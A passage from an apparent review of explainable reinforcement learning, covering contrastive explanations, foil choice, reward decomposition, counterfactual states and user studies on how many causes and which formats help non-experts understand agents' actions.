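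Even finding a flaw may depend on how strange the highlighted object looks. The Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle had saliency maps that looked sensible. Researchers could test this by showing those maps to non-experts and asking whether the agent could still play if its opponent became invisible. Many would probably say yes, and the maps might make them more confident in that wrong answer.

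## Explaining why one action was chosen rather than another

Someone who asks why the cooking agent diced the potato may want to know why it didn't slice the potato, or why it didn't dice the carrot instead. A saliency map would look much the same in either case. A contrastive explanation answers one of these questions by comparing the chosen action with a stated alternative, the foil. The usual argument for explaining agents this way has three steps:

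1. People who ask why something happened have an alternative in mind.
2. To answer them, it is enough to mention what differs between the actual event and the alternative.
3. Contrastive explanations are therefore shorter than complete ones and easier to understand.

Researchers often cite Tim Miller's 2019 review of social-science research in support of this argument.

### Which alternative the person has in mind

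*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton, who held that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". But the philosopher Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, claims only that many why-questions are contrastive, and the philosopher Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, treats plain and contrastive why-questions as separate kinds.

The practical problem for a system that explains an agent is picking the right foil, the alternative that the agent's action is compared with, because a real cause can explain the action against one foil but not another. In Lipton's example, a drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than last year. It doesn't explain why India had a famine when another country with the same drought did not, which may be because India hadn't stored enough food.

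In the kitchen, too, the explanation depends on the foil. The two-step policy diced the potato rather than slicing it because of the edge (potato, needs, diced), and it diced the potato rather than the carrot because the carrot wasn't in the recipe. If a system guesses the wrong foil, its explanation will be true but won't answer the user's question.

A well-chosen foil, the alternative that the explanation compares against, excludes many irrelevant causes. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke. A full list of the causes of the smoke would include many things the car needs to run at all. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally narrows the list to the fault. Contrast is therefore useful for debugging, where a person usually knows what the agent should have done.

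### Finding what differs

Lipton's difference condition is a more exact version of step 2. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q failed to happen. Suppose Smith develops paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's untreated syphilis explains the contrast if Jones never had syphilis. If Jones had it too, it helped cause Smith's paresis but doesn't explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis.

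This comparison involves two real people, but when an agent dices rather than slices, there is only one kitchen, and every input is the same for both actions. Lipton recognises that his model works smoothly only when there are two actual cases. For example, the mercury in a thermometer rises rather than falls because the temperature went up, but there is no second thermometer to compare it with.

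Methods for explaining agents therefore have to construct the second case. They can work out what would follow from the alternative action and compare the consequences. The explanation might then be that slicing the potato would have ended the game. They can also change the state until the agent takes the alternative action, then compare the inputs. In that case, the explanation might be that the agent would have sliced the potato if the recipe had asked for slices.

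Lipton also leaves open what to do when several differences work against each other. Agents usually face this situation, because most actions have drawbacks as well as benefits.

### Simulating both courses of action

In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) explain the actions of an agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal in the opposite corner. The agent must avoid traps and a monster, and it receives a small penalty for entering the forest. A user might ask why it goes up and then right, instead of right until it hits a wall and then up.

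The method turns this question into a foil policy by adding a bonus to the agent's action values:

Q_foil(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Q_user(s, a)

The bonus makes the actions the user asked about look slightly better than the agent's own choices. Its strength falls in proportion to exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the current state. If σ is 2 squares, the bonus has 37% of its strength two squares away and almost none six squares away, where the agent returns to its usual behaviour.

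A program then simulates both policies for a number of steps. It translates each result into a list of descriptions that people chose in advance, such as "next to the forest" or "in a trap", and compares the two lists. If both routes pass the forest, the explanation leaves it out. The simulation and the translation may both rely on learned models, and an error in either would make the explanation wrong.

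The items that remain depend on how the program compares the lists. Suppose the agent's route reaches the goal and the user's route ends in a trap. One version of the method lists only what is unique to the agent's route, so it mentions the goal but not the trap. Another version lists what is unique to each route, so it mentions both. The user probably most needs to hear about the trap, so the second version seems better here.

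Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for this grid and asked which helped them more and which properties had guided their choice. People tended to prefer explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy rather than its next action, and explanations that gave a lot of information rather than a little.

This doesn't fit well with the idea that people want the shortest answer. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a 2025 study of agents that work in teams, participants likewise gave higher ratings to the more complex of two kinds of explanation. But the grid study measured only preferences, and the best next action was usually obvious, as van der Waa and colleagues point out. They also didn't ask about contrast as a property, although some examples were contrastive and others listed every consequence.

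### Dividing the reward into types

A list of consequences doesn't show how much each one matters to the agent. Reward decomposition does. The designers divide the reward into types, such as damage to enemies and damage to allies, and the agent learns a separate action value for each:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The sum runs over the reward types c. The reward bars in the experiment by Anderson and colleagues displayed these values. Researchers had earlier used the same division to speed up learning. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, used it to explain why an agent prefers action a to action b, by comparing the two actions on each type:

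Δ_c = Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, b)

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example from a video game with one reward component for a gopher and another for the ground. Moving left scored 0.396 higher on the gopher component than moving left while firing, and 0.047 lower on the ground component, so the gopher component accounts for the choice to move left without firing.

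With more types, the list of differences may be too long to read. Suppose a delivery robot takes a long route rather than a short one for the following reasons.

| Reward type | Advantage of the long route |
|---|---|
| Keeping away from people | +5 |
| Smooth ride | +3 |
| Low noise | +1 |
| Time | −4 |
| Energy | −2 |

The minimal sufficient explanation is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The disadvantages add up to 6. The largest advantage is only 5, and adding the +1 for noise brings the total to 6, which equals the disadvantages but doesn't outweigh them. The two largest advantages add up to 8, so the explanation is {5, 3}. In words, the robot takes the long route because it keeps the robot away from people and gives a smoother ride.

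This is a workable answer to Lipton's question about opposing differences, but a customer who hears only about the two benefits doesn't learn that the delivery will be late. "Sufficient" also has a narrower meaning here than in formal verification. The two advantages are enough to outweigh the losses in this state, but they don't identify any inputs that determine the action.

The designers have to choose reward types that people understand, and an agent that learned from a single total reward needs retraining. But the explanation is faithful to the agent's choice, because the agent adds up these values to make it. The values can still be wrong about the world, like the penalties that the strategy-game agent expected.

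Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, extended the idea to consequences that aren't rewards. Their network predicts the future totals of features that people have named and calculates each action's value from those predictions:

Q(s, a) = C( F₁(s, a), …, Fₙ(s, a) )

Here each F is a prediction, and C is a learned function that combines them. The agent uses these predictions to choose an action; another program doesn't add them afterwards to explain the choice. Because C needn't be a simple sum, the method has to work out how much each prediction contributes to the difference between two actions before it can look for a minimal sufficient explanation.

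### Changing the state until the action changes

A counterfactual state describes inputs, unlike simulated outcomes, reward types and predicted features, which are all consequences. It is a version of the current state, changed as little as possible, in which the agent would take a different action. It resembles a contrastive example from formal verification, but it gives specific new input values and usually comes without a proof.

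For the agent that dices whatever it holds, no change to the recipe would work, so the search itself would reveal the flaw.

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) generates counterfactual screens for Atari agents. It groups recorded screens by the action the agent took. A generator network learns to convert a screen from one group into a screen from another, for instance from "left" to "right". A second network penalises results that look unrealistic or seem to belong to the wrong group. Training also requires that converting the new screen back restore the original, to discourage unnecessary changes.

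In one Ms. Pacman example, the agent doesn't take the shortest route to a pill. In the counterfactual screen, where no ghost is near that route, the agent would take it. This suggests that the agent was avoiding the ghost, rather than failing to find the route.

However, the generator often fails. When Huber and colleagues gave its screens to the agents, the three Ms. Pacman agents took the intended action in only 46% to 59% of cases, and two Space Invaders agents did so in 53% and 70%. The only earlier method for such agents succeeded in 17% to 28% of cases.

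Huber and colleagues then tested the screens on people. One of the three Ms. Pacman agents was rewarded for the usual score, which favours eating blue ghosts, another for eating power pills and the third for surviving. Participants saw five important moments from each agent's play and selected the objects that mattered most to its strategy, for a maximum of three points. Those who saw no counterfactual screens averaged 0.80 points, and those who saw screens from the earlier method averaged 1.18. Those who saw screens from GANterfactual-RL averaged 1.65, significantly more than either of the other groups.

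The extra understanding didn't help people choose which agent would survive longer or score more points, and it didn't make them more satisfied. The one-sided test for higher satisfaction with GANterfactual-RL than with no counterfactuals gave p = .996, so a test for lower satisfaction would have given about .004. People probably liked the task less with the counterfactual screens, and some complained about visual flaws in the images.

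The size of the benefit is uncertain because Huber and colleagues removed seven of the 30 people in the GANterfactual-RL group and nobody from the group without counterfactuals. One reason for removal was never looking at the counterfactual screens, which could only apply to people who had them. The remaining 23 may therefore have been more attentive than average.

It's also odd that the screens helped at all if, as the earlier tests suggest, about half of them showed the wrong action. People may have learned mainly from seeing which objects changed.

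Huber and colleagues compare their result with those of two similar experiments. Their participants scored 1.65 points, which is 55% of the maximum. Participants scored 37% in the 2021 study of saliency maps, and 60% with reward decomposition in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon and colleagues, 2022). The experiments used different agents and questions, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

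### Counterfactual states for a bike-sharing system

Outside video games, even the smallest change to the state that would make an agent choose a different action may be large. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) explains the decisions of an agent that moves bikes between five stations in a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. Its state has 38 features, including the weather and the number of bikes at each station. Each action specifies where to collect bikes, where to take them and how many to move.

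One study adapted GANterfactual-RL to work with lists of numbers and compared it with three versions of RACCER, a method that searches for states the agent could actually reach. The basic version uses a tree search. RACCER-Advance looks for future events that would lead to a different decision, and RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps to find what would have had to happen differently. Looking back could help when the reason for an action is something the agent did earlier, such as picking up a key.

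| Method | Seconds per explanation | Features changed | Explanations that describe possible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Under 0.001 | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER | 191 | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 | 59% | 100% |

GANterfactual-RL is fast only after about 16 hours of training, and nearly a fifth of the states it generates are impossible, such as a station holding more bikes than it has room for. RACCER changes the fewest features, but that is still about 12 of 38 (31%). A person would have to work out which of those changes led to the different action, which contrastive explanations are supposed to make unnecessary.

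Gajcin and colleagues also accepted any different action as the alternative. A counterfactual could therefore explain why the agent moved eight bikes rather than seven, even when the user wanted to know why it chose that station. They haven't yet tested the explanations on people.

### Contrasting habits instead of single decisions

Some behaviour is puzzling only when it recurs. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that plays "The Final Countdown" for 10% of requests. Each choice may be reasonable on its own, so explaining one wouldn't reveal the problem.

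Their proposal, behaviour-explainable reinforcement learning (BXRL), describes a habit as a behaviour measure. This is any function m that gives a policy π a number for how strongly it shows the habit. A contrastive measure can compare two actions in the same situation o, or the same action in two situations:

m(π) = π(overtake | o) − π(stay in lane | o)

m(π) = π(overtake | o₁) − π(overtake | o₂)

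If a driving agent overtakes with probability 0.7 and stays in its lane with probability 0.2, the first measure is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Averaging this measure over many situations gives the strength of the agent's tendency to overtake rather than stay in its lane. Comparing two situations fits Lipton's difference condition more easily, because the two cases have different inputs.

Using Shapley values to divide such a measure among the inputs would score each input by its effect on this choice between actions. A list of consequences or a counterfactual state does not provide these scores.

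Choosing the situations is difficult, though. If one agent starts to overtake when 20 metres behind another car and a second agent starts at 10 metres, a measure based only on the 20-metre situation would make the second agent seem to overtake rarely. Rachum and colleagues built a driving simulator in which researchers can define such measures, but the proposal remains untested.

### Bob's route, with and without Alice

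*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) is the most direct test of whether contrast makes explanations easier to use. Participants predicted the moves of a player named Bob in a maze of 20 by 20 squares. Bob could move up, down, left or right, or stay put.

A complete explanation was a decision tree that gave Bob's action in every square. A contrastive explanation was a tree that gave Bob's action only where it differed from that of another player, Alice. Everywhere else it read "same as Alice". In symbols, for Bob's policy π and Alice's policy π_A:

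explanation(s) = π(s) if π(s) ≠ π_A(s), and "same as Alice" otherwise

Participants first had to memorise Alice's policy, which was to move up in the lower half of the maze, move down in the upper half, and stay put if the way was blocked. Halfway through the contrastive questions, 98% could still apply it correctly.

Small trees had a depth of 3 and four or five end points, and large trees had a depth of 5 and nine or ten end points. Narayanan and colleagues selected policies for all four combinations of sizes, so the contrastive tree was sometimes the larger one. It can be larger because describing where two policies differ may take more conditions than describing one of them. Contrast shortens an explanation only when the foil and the policy overlap in a way that makes their differences simple to describe.

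The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 people because they failed the practice questions twice. The remaining 51 each answered one question for every combination of sizes and type of explanation.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Response time | Rated difficulty | Correct: complete, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference (p = .052) | Complete easier | 86%, 80% |
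| Small | Large | Complete faster | Complete easier | 83%, 72% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference | 84%, 92% |
| Large | Large | Complete faster | No significant difference | 90%, 80% |

When the complete tree was no larger than the contrastive one, people answered faster with the complete tree or found it easier, and in one case both. Contrastive trees were never significantly better on any measure, even when they were about half the size of the complete ones. Their 92% accuracy in that case is the only sign of an advantage, and it could easily be due to chance.

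The most likely reason is that recalling the foil takes extra work. A person who reached "same as Alice" had to remember Alice's rule, apply it and check for obstacles. Half the questions led to such an end point and half led directly to an action, so comparing response times between the two halves would help test this. With much larger policies, the shorter length might be worth the extra work, as Narayanan and colleagues suggest, but they only used trees that fit on a screen.

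The exclusions also limit what the result shows about non-experts, because more than 40% of the volunteers couldn't reliably use the explanations even after training.

### Agents with written goals

A more recent experiment had results more favorable to contrastive explanations. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which don't learn by reinforcement learning. Their designers write out the agents' goals and the possible ways to achieve them as a tree, with the conditions for each option. A program can therefore read an agent's reasons from the tree instead of inferring them from a network.

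In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts:

- It wants kitchen coffee.
- It has its own card.
- A colleague's card is also available.
- Ann, whose office has a coffee machine, is out.
- It would rather use its own card than a colleague's.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

If someone asks why the program fetched its own card instead of the colleague's, it removes from the explanation whatever applies equally to both options, such as the goal of getting kitchen coffee. This leaves only two reasons, that it has its own card and that it prefers to use that card.

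Winikoff compared the lengths of full and contrastive explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once the full explanation had more than about 10 parts, the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing, so the difference in length increased with the complexity of the agent. This supports the claim that contrast makes explanations shorter, at least when the two options share most of their causes.

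The effect on people was less consistent. After exclusions, 104 participants read about a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones, and a third received none. At the end, all participants compared full and contrastive explanations. They preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two.

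People with contrastive explanations trusted the systems more. Their median trust rating for the pancake robot was 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for people with full explanations. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. People with contrastive explanations also felt that they understood the system better, but in only one of six scenarios. Even if the explanations had no effect, six independent tests would produce at least one such result about 26% of the time.

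The difference in trust may have arisen because full explanations lowered it, rather than because contrastive explanations raised it. People who received no explanation had median ratings between those of the other two groups, and neither group's ratings differed significantly from theirs. In two scenarios, people without explanations were significantly more confident that the system had acted correctly than people with full explanations were.

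### Why the two experiments differ

The maze trees describe what Bob does but not why. "Same as Alice" saves space, but it doesn't meet Lipton's condition, which requires citing a cause that was present in one case and absent in the other. Winikoff's explanations give reasons, and nobody had to memorise a foil to use them. Each one also explains a single action, whereas each maze tree covers a whole policy.

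The experiments also measured different things. One measured how well people predicted Bob's move, which has a right answer, while Winikoff's measured trust, which doesn't. Contrast could raise trust without improving prediction, so the two results may be compatible. Because Winikoff's systems behaved sensibly, the experiment also can't show whether a contrastive explanation would help someone notice a mistake. Winikoff mentions an earlier study of automated driving with a similar split. Contrastive explanations didn't improve people's understanding of the car, but they did help people judge who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

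One of Winikoff's scenarios also shows the effect of choosing the wrong foil. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with tossing the pancake in the air. The explanation omitted the fact that the pancake was ready to flip because this applied to both options. Participants preferred the full explanation, possibly because they wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment.

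Winikoff's remedy is to let users name the foil themselves. That should work well for a doctor or driver who expected a particular action. It helps people less if they don't know what else the agent could have done, and they may first need a list of its options.

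## How many elements an explanation should show

Naming a foil narrows an explanation, but the explanation can still include more causes than most people want to read, as it did in the bike-sharing system. Someone then has to decide how many to show.

### Sparse policies and selected causes

Suppose two cooking agents each dice a potato, and both explanations list the same two edges: (potato, needs, diced) and (knife, in, player). The first agent's policy is sparse and uses only these two edges, so its explanation is complete. The second agent's policy uses 40 edges, and a program selected the two with the highest scores for the explanation. Changing one of the other 38 edges might have changed the action, but a reader can't tell from the lists which explanation is complete.

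A sufficient set is somewhere in between. Leaving out the other inputs is safe when explaining this action, though perhaps not the next one.

Sparsity has to be built into the policy and may make it perform worse, whereas selection works on any policy. With selection, the program can also choose different causes for different people.

### How people choose causes

The case for showing only a few elements comes largely from studies of how people explain things to one another. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017 preprint of the 2019 review) reports that people rarely expect a complete cause and instead pick one or two causes. In one experiment, participants read a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident. The story's causal chain has more than 20 events and 30 causes, but people mention only a handful of them.

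People tend to choose abnormal causes. They would explain the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger by its faulty seals but not by the oxygen in the atmosphere, although the explosion needed both. In the car accident story, some participants read that the victim had taken an unusual route home, and others read that he had left work early. Each group tended to focus on the unusual event in its version. They didn't simply choose the least probable event, so an abnormal cause isn't the same as a statistically rare one.

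A cause also has to be relevant to the question, which often means that it distinguishes what happened from the foil. Finally, people leave out what the listener already knows. Miller describes an experiment in which participants read a police report about an assault that followed a school fight, then explained the assault to someone who already knew about the attacker's character, the circumstances of the fight, or neither. Participants adjusted their explanations to include causes they thought the listener didn't know.

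### How algorithms choose causes

Algorithms usually shorten the list of inputs by keeping every input that scores above a threshold, keeping a fixed number of inputs, or looking for the smallest sufficient set. Suppose five inputs score 0.40, 0.38, 0.37, 0.36 and 0.02. A threshold of 0.3 keeps the first four, while a cap of three drops the fourth, although it scores almost as much as the third.

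Some of these rules partly resemble how people select what to include in an explanation. Mu and colleagues mined their supporting edges with a score that is zero for any edge present in every state, much as people leave out oxygen when explaining a fire. But none of the three rules depends on who is asking.

For example, suppose a knife is within reach, and an agent takes it if the recipe calls for diced potato, or if the recipe calls for sliced carrot and the agent is holding the carrot. When both conditions are true, the smallest sufficient set is the single edge (potato, needs, diced). The other minimal set has two edges, (carrot, needs, sliced) and (carrot, in, player).

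Suppose a cook has read the recipe but didn't see the agent pick up the carrot. The cook thinks the agent has nothing to cut and asks why it is taking a knife. The smallest sufficient set of elements only repeats a line of the recipe. Only the longer set includes the one fact the cook didn't know, (carrot, in, player), which means that the agent has the carrot.

Miller describes a formal model by Halpern and Pearl that captures this difference. It represents the listener's knowledge as the set of situations they consider possible, and a useful explanation rules some of them out. The cook doesn't know whether the agent is holding a carrot. The potato edge leaves both possibilities open, but (carrot, in, player) rules out the possibility that the agent has no carrot.

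However, the longer set makes the agent seem more sensible than it is, because the agent would have taken the knife even with empty hands. An engineer checking the policy needs the shorter set. So the right selection depends on whether the person needs to learn something about the kitchen or about the policy.

To choose how many elements to show, a program needs some record of what the person knows. EDGE, a system from the early 1990s that explained complex principles in dialogue, kept such a record by asking users what they knew and noting when they asked for clarification. Its evaluation was only anecdotal, with a small set of people.

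### Explaining only the critical states of a route

Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, tested whether people benefit when a robot explains only selected parts of its route. They selected states rather than inputs, keeping only those where the choice of action makes a large enough difference.

Their worked example is a robot crossing a grid of 25 squares. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. The method first computes the expected remaining distance after each available action:

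impact(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × expected distance from s′

The sum runs over the squares s′ where the robot might end up. A state is critical if its highest and lowest impacts differ by more than a threshold α.

From square 10, the robot can go east to square 11, where the expected distance to the destination is 5.555, or south to square 15, where it is 9.999. If the move fails, the robot stays in square 10, where the expected distance is 6.666.

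impact of east = 0.9 × 5.555 + 0.1 × 6.666 ≈ 5.67

impact of south = 0.9 × 9.999 + 0.1 × 6.666 ≈ 9.67

The difference is 4, and Chen and colleagues set α to 0 in this example, so square 10 is critical. Four of the route's seven moves start from critical squares.

They also computed two kinds of reason for a move. "Responsibility" measures how much the action affects the distance, compared with the alternative. "Constrictiveness" concerns how many choices remain later. Going east from square 10 is more flexible than going south because it leaves four choices at later critical squares instead of two.

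In the experiment, 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, saw routes on three maps of 100 squares each. Each route came with seven types of explanation.

| Type | Content |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| One move | The robot's move at one square |
| One move, with responsibility | The move, and that it leads to the shortest route |
| One move, with constrictiveness | The move, and that it leads to the most flexible route |
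| Whole route | Every move |
| Critical states | The moves at critical squares, and a note that all other choices lead to equivalent routes |
| Critical states, with reasons | The same, with one or both reasons for each move |

Participants rated on a five-point scale how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it to be correct. They rated the critical states lower than the whole route on both measures, but spent less time on them. The whole route was preferred by 57.7% of participants and the critical states by 26.3%. Giving a reason helped more than showing fewer states. People understood a single move better when it came with either of two reasons, and trusted it more when they read that it led to the shortest route.

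In the worked example, the omitted moves did not affect the length of the route, and the explanation included this information. Participants who saw explanations of this kind still felt that they understood less, which weakens the case for showing only selected elements.

But the evidence is weak. Participants rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they could predict the robot's moves. The statistical test compared all seven types at once, including no explanation, so it doesn't show that the difference between the whole route and the critical states was significant. It also treated 2,100 ratings as independent, although each person gave 21. Chen and colleagues expect selection to matter more with millions of states, which is plausible, but they tested only small maps.

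In a follow-up study, *Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback* (Boggess, Chen and Feng, 2020), 88 people chose how much detail they wanted. Of these, 69 chose "all information" and 19 chose "important information". People were more satisfied with the personalised explanations than with a bare statement of the robot's move, but didn't rate their understanding any higher.

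These preferences agree with van der Waa and colleagues' earlier finding that people liked explanations with plenty of information. They are harder to reconcile with Miller's account, in which one or two causes are usually enough. The difference may arise because someone who gets a short answer from another person can ask for more. About 83% of participants in the follow-up liked being able to ask the system further questions.

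### Loans, diagnoses and film recommendations

A larger survey also found that people often prefer fuller explanations, but it used written examples of algorithmic decisions rather than reinforcement-learning agents. Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked 698 people to imagine receiving a decision from an AI system, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation. Each person read one of six scenarios and ranked six explanations of the decision.

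The complete explanation, which listed all the causes and made no comparisons, ranked highest overall for being understandable, trustworthy and useful. People had more trouble picking out the important information in it, but felt it helped them most to understand the decision.

The exception was the refused loan, where people preferred short explanations of what would have got it approved, or of how a successful applicant differed from them. This makes sense if a refused applicant mainly wants to know what to change.

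Length alone doesn't account for the rankings. Another explanation was just as thorough but compared the person with similar people who had received the same decision. It ranked second to last for trust and usefulness. Some participants disliked any comparison with others.

The rankings may also partly reflect what people already believed. In written comments, 135 participants justified their choices by citing particular features, and one wrote that "income matters". An explanation that mentions a familiar cause may rank highly even if the system hardly used it. The survey didn't test whether participants understood the decisions correctly.

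### Letting people decide what stays highlighted

If people differ in what they find relevant, a program could ask them. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Selective Explanations* with an AI system that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative. This is text classification, not reinforcement learning. The usual explanation highlights the ten words with the highest scores. They collected people's opinions on which words were relevant, trained a small model to predict those opinions for new reviews, and greyed out highlighted words that the model predicted people would consider irrelevant.

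In the first experiment, 118 people judged reviews with the AI's help. Those who saw selective explanations first gave their own opinions on the words. They felt they understood the AI better than people who saw the ordinary highlighting, but they weren't significantly more accurate and found the task more mentally demanding.

The second experiment, with 161 people, used the combined opinions of earlier participants instead. When each person saw a random sample of reviews, selection raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8%. It also reduced over-reliance (how often people agree with the AI when it is wrong) from 44.4% to 31.5%. Neither improved when people saw the fixed set of 20 reviews from the first experiment. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the fixed set, in which two reviews accounted for most of the mistakes.

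The benefit probably came from showing words that people considered relevant, rather than from a better view of the AI's reasoning. When the AI was wrong, 35.9% of the words in the ordinary highlighting supported the correct answer, compared with 43.5% after selection greyed out words like "this" and "to".

The same method could hide an agent's flaws. In Pong, a program that followed people's judgement might grey out the opponent's paddle, which some agents depended on. Lai and colleagues recognise that selection can conflict with faithfulness. They suggest selecting inputs that people find surprising when the goal is debugging, and inputs that a person can change when that person wants a different decision. They also greyed words out instead of removing them, so the full explanation remained visible.

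Later work has applied selection to other parts of an explanation. *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (2024) predicts how each explanation would affect a user's decision and chooses those that should improve it. This could reduce mistakes, but it also gives the program more control over what people decide. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) uses people's feedback in navigation tasks to choose the format of an explanation, not which inputs it includes.

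### When a short list looks complete

People may assume that anything missing from an explanation doesn't matter. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested 200 people for a related mistake. Of these, 79% had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw truthful explanations of simple models that predict disease risk, then answered questions about what each explanation stated and about something it left open.

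One explanation named two features that would have to change for the prediction to change. Only 39% of participants recognised that this doesn't show how important those features are, and participants did even worse with the other three types of explanation. A chart of feature importance was among the easiest to understand but also among the most misleading, and people who misread it were more confident than those who recognised its limits. The experiment shows that people read too much into true explanations. Xuan and colleagues didn't compare short lists with long ones, so it doesn't show whether shortening a list makes this worse.

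*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) showed that an explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still mislead domain experts into trusting a model with serious biases.

Showing everything also has drawbacks. In the strategy-game experiment by Anderson and colleagues, people who saw every explanation were the most likely to run out of time. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 2018 experiment by Narayanan and colleagues, separate from the maze study, in which larger explanations made the 100 participants slower and less satisfied. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes research that found a "sweet spot" between too much detail and too little.

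Extra details can also distort people's conclusions. Miller describes an experiment in which people predicted a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Adding irrelevant facts about him made their predictions less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared in a further experiment in which people were told that the facts had been chosen at random. Without being told this, people had apparently assumed that the facts were mentioned because they mattered.

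A short list could mislead people, because they may assume that an omitted input was unimportant. One remedy is to state what the omission means. If the program has found a sufficient set, the explanation can say that no other input could have changed this action while the listed ones stayed the same. That isn't guaranteed if the program only kept the two inputs with the highest scores, but the explanation can still give the number of inputs left out and let people see them on request.

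## Whether other formats serve non-experts better

People may find a short list of inputs hard to use because of its form or because it leaves out something they need. If the form is the problem, a sentence might work better than scores or highlighting. But better wording wouldn't add missing information, such as whether the agent is chasing a highlighted ghost or avoiding it. To find out which problem matters more, researchers would have to change only an explanation's form or only its content, and few have done so.

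### Seven formats for the same kind of advice

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation. The 286 participants read short paragraphs about imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions that required common sense. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question. In five of the 14 main scenarios, the suggestion was wrong and the explanation supported the wrong answer. The researchers wrote all the explanations, so the experiment didn't involve a reinforcement-learning agent.

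The explanation format made no significant difference to the objective measures: how many questions people answered correctly, how long they took and how often they followed the agent's advice. Results were also similar when people saw no explanation.

Their opinions did differ. Participants rated the explanations on 30 questions, for a total between 30 and 210.

| Explanation | What people saw | Average rating |
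|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | What would have to change for the second-likeliest answer to be right | 177 |
| Case-based | Three similar examples with their answers | 172 |
| Sentence | The most relevant feature, in words | 170 |
| Feature importance | A relevance score for each feature | 167 |
| Expert vote | The percentage of experts who chose each answer | 166 |
| Decision tree | A flow chart with three true-or-false checks | 164 |
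| None | Only the suggestion | 158 |
| Probability scores | The probability of each answer | 145 |

Probability scores did significantly worse than each of the other six formats, and only counterfactual explanations did significantly better than no explanation. Trust in the agent didn't differ significantly between the groups.

Two pairs of formats come close to isolating the effect of format. The sentence about the most relevant feature scored only 3 points higher than the table of feature scores. The expert vote scored 21 points higher than the table of probabilities, but it also differed in content, describing people's votes instead of the agent's own confidence.

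The ratings are hard to interpret. People who saw no explanations still averaged 158 on a survey with items such as "The explanations were useful", so their answers must have reflected something else, perhaps their opinion of the suggestions. The ratings also correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.15).

The objective results suggest that changing the format isn't enough. But explanations had little chance to help in this experiment, because participants were told that a different agent advised them each time and so had no single agent to learn about.

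### Turning action values into chances of success

In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) tested explanations of robots' actions in four settings, including a robot arm that sorts objects and a small humanoid robot that walks to a table. Participants saw the situation before and after an action, then read an explanation that was either technical (for example, moving right had a Q-value of 0.621) or stated as a probability (for example, the robot had an 89.7% chance of reaching the table).

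In this example, both explanations come from the same number. One of the researchers' methods estimates the probability of success directly from the action value:

P ≈ ½ log₁₀( Q / R ) + 1

R is the total reward for finishing the task, and the method limits P to between 0 and 1. If Q is 0.621 and R is 1, P is 0.897.

The analysis included 183 people, of whom 84 rated their machine-learning expertise at 2 or less out of 10. On average, these non-experts rated the usefulness of the technical explanations at 1.94 out of 10 and the probabilities at 7.56. The 22 people who rated their expertise at 8 or more gave average ratings of 7.33 and 8.36, respectively. The probability explanations also named the goal, which the technical ones didn't, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from using probabilities. Participants did not have to predict what the robot would do.

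The percentage can also mislead. In the cooking game, taking the knife was worth 0.9 because the agent would earn its point one step later. The formula turns this into a 97.7% chance of success, although the agent is certain to earn the point if it plays well. A reader would wrongly conclude that the agent sometimes fails.

Non-experts also rated answers that compared two actions higher (7.88) than answers about one action (7.25). But the two kinds of answer explained different moves, so the comparison may not be the reason for the higher ratings.

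### Explaining which rewards influenced a choice

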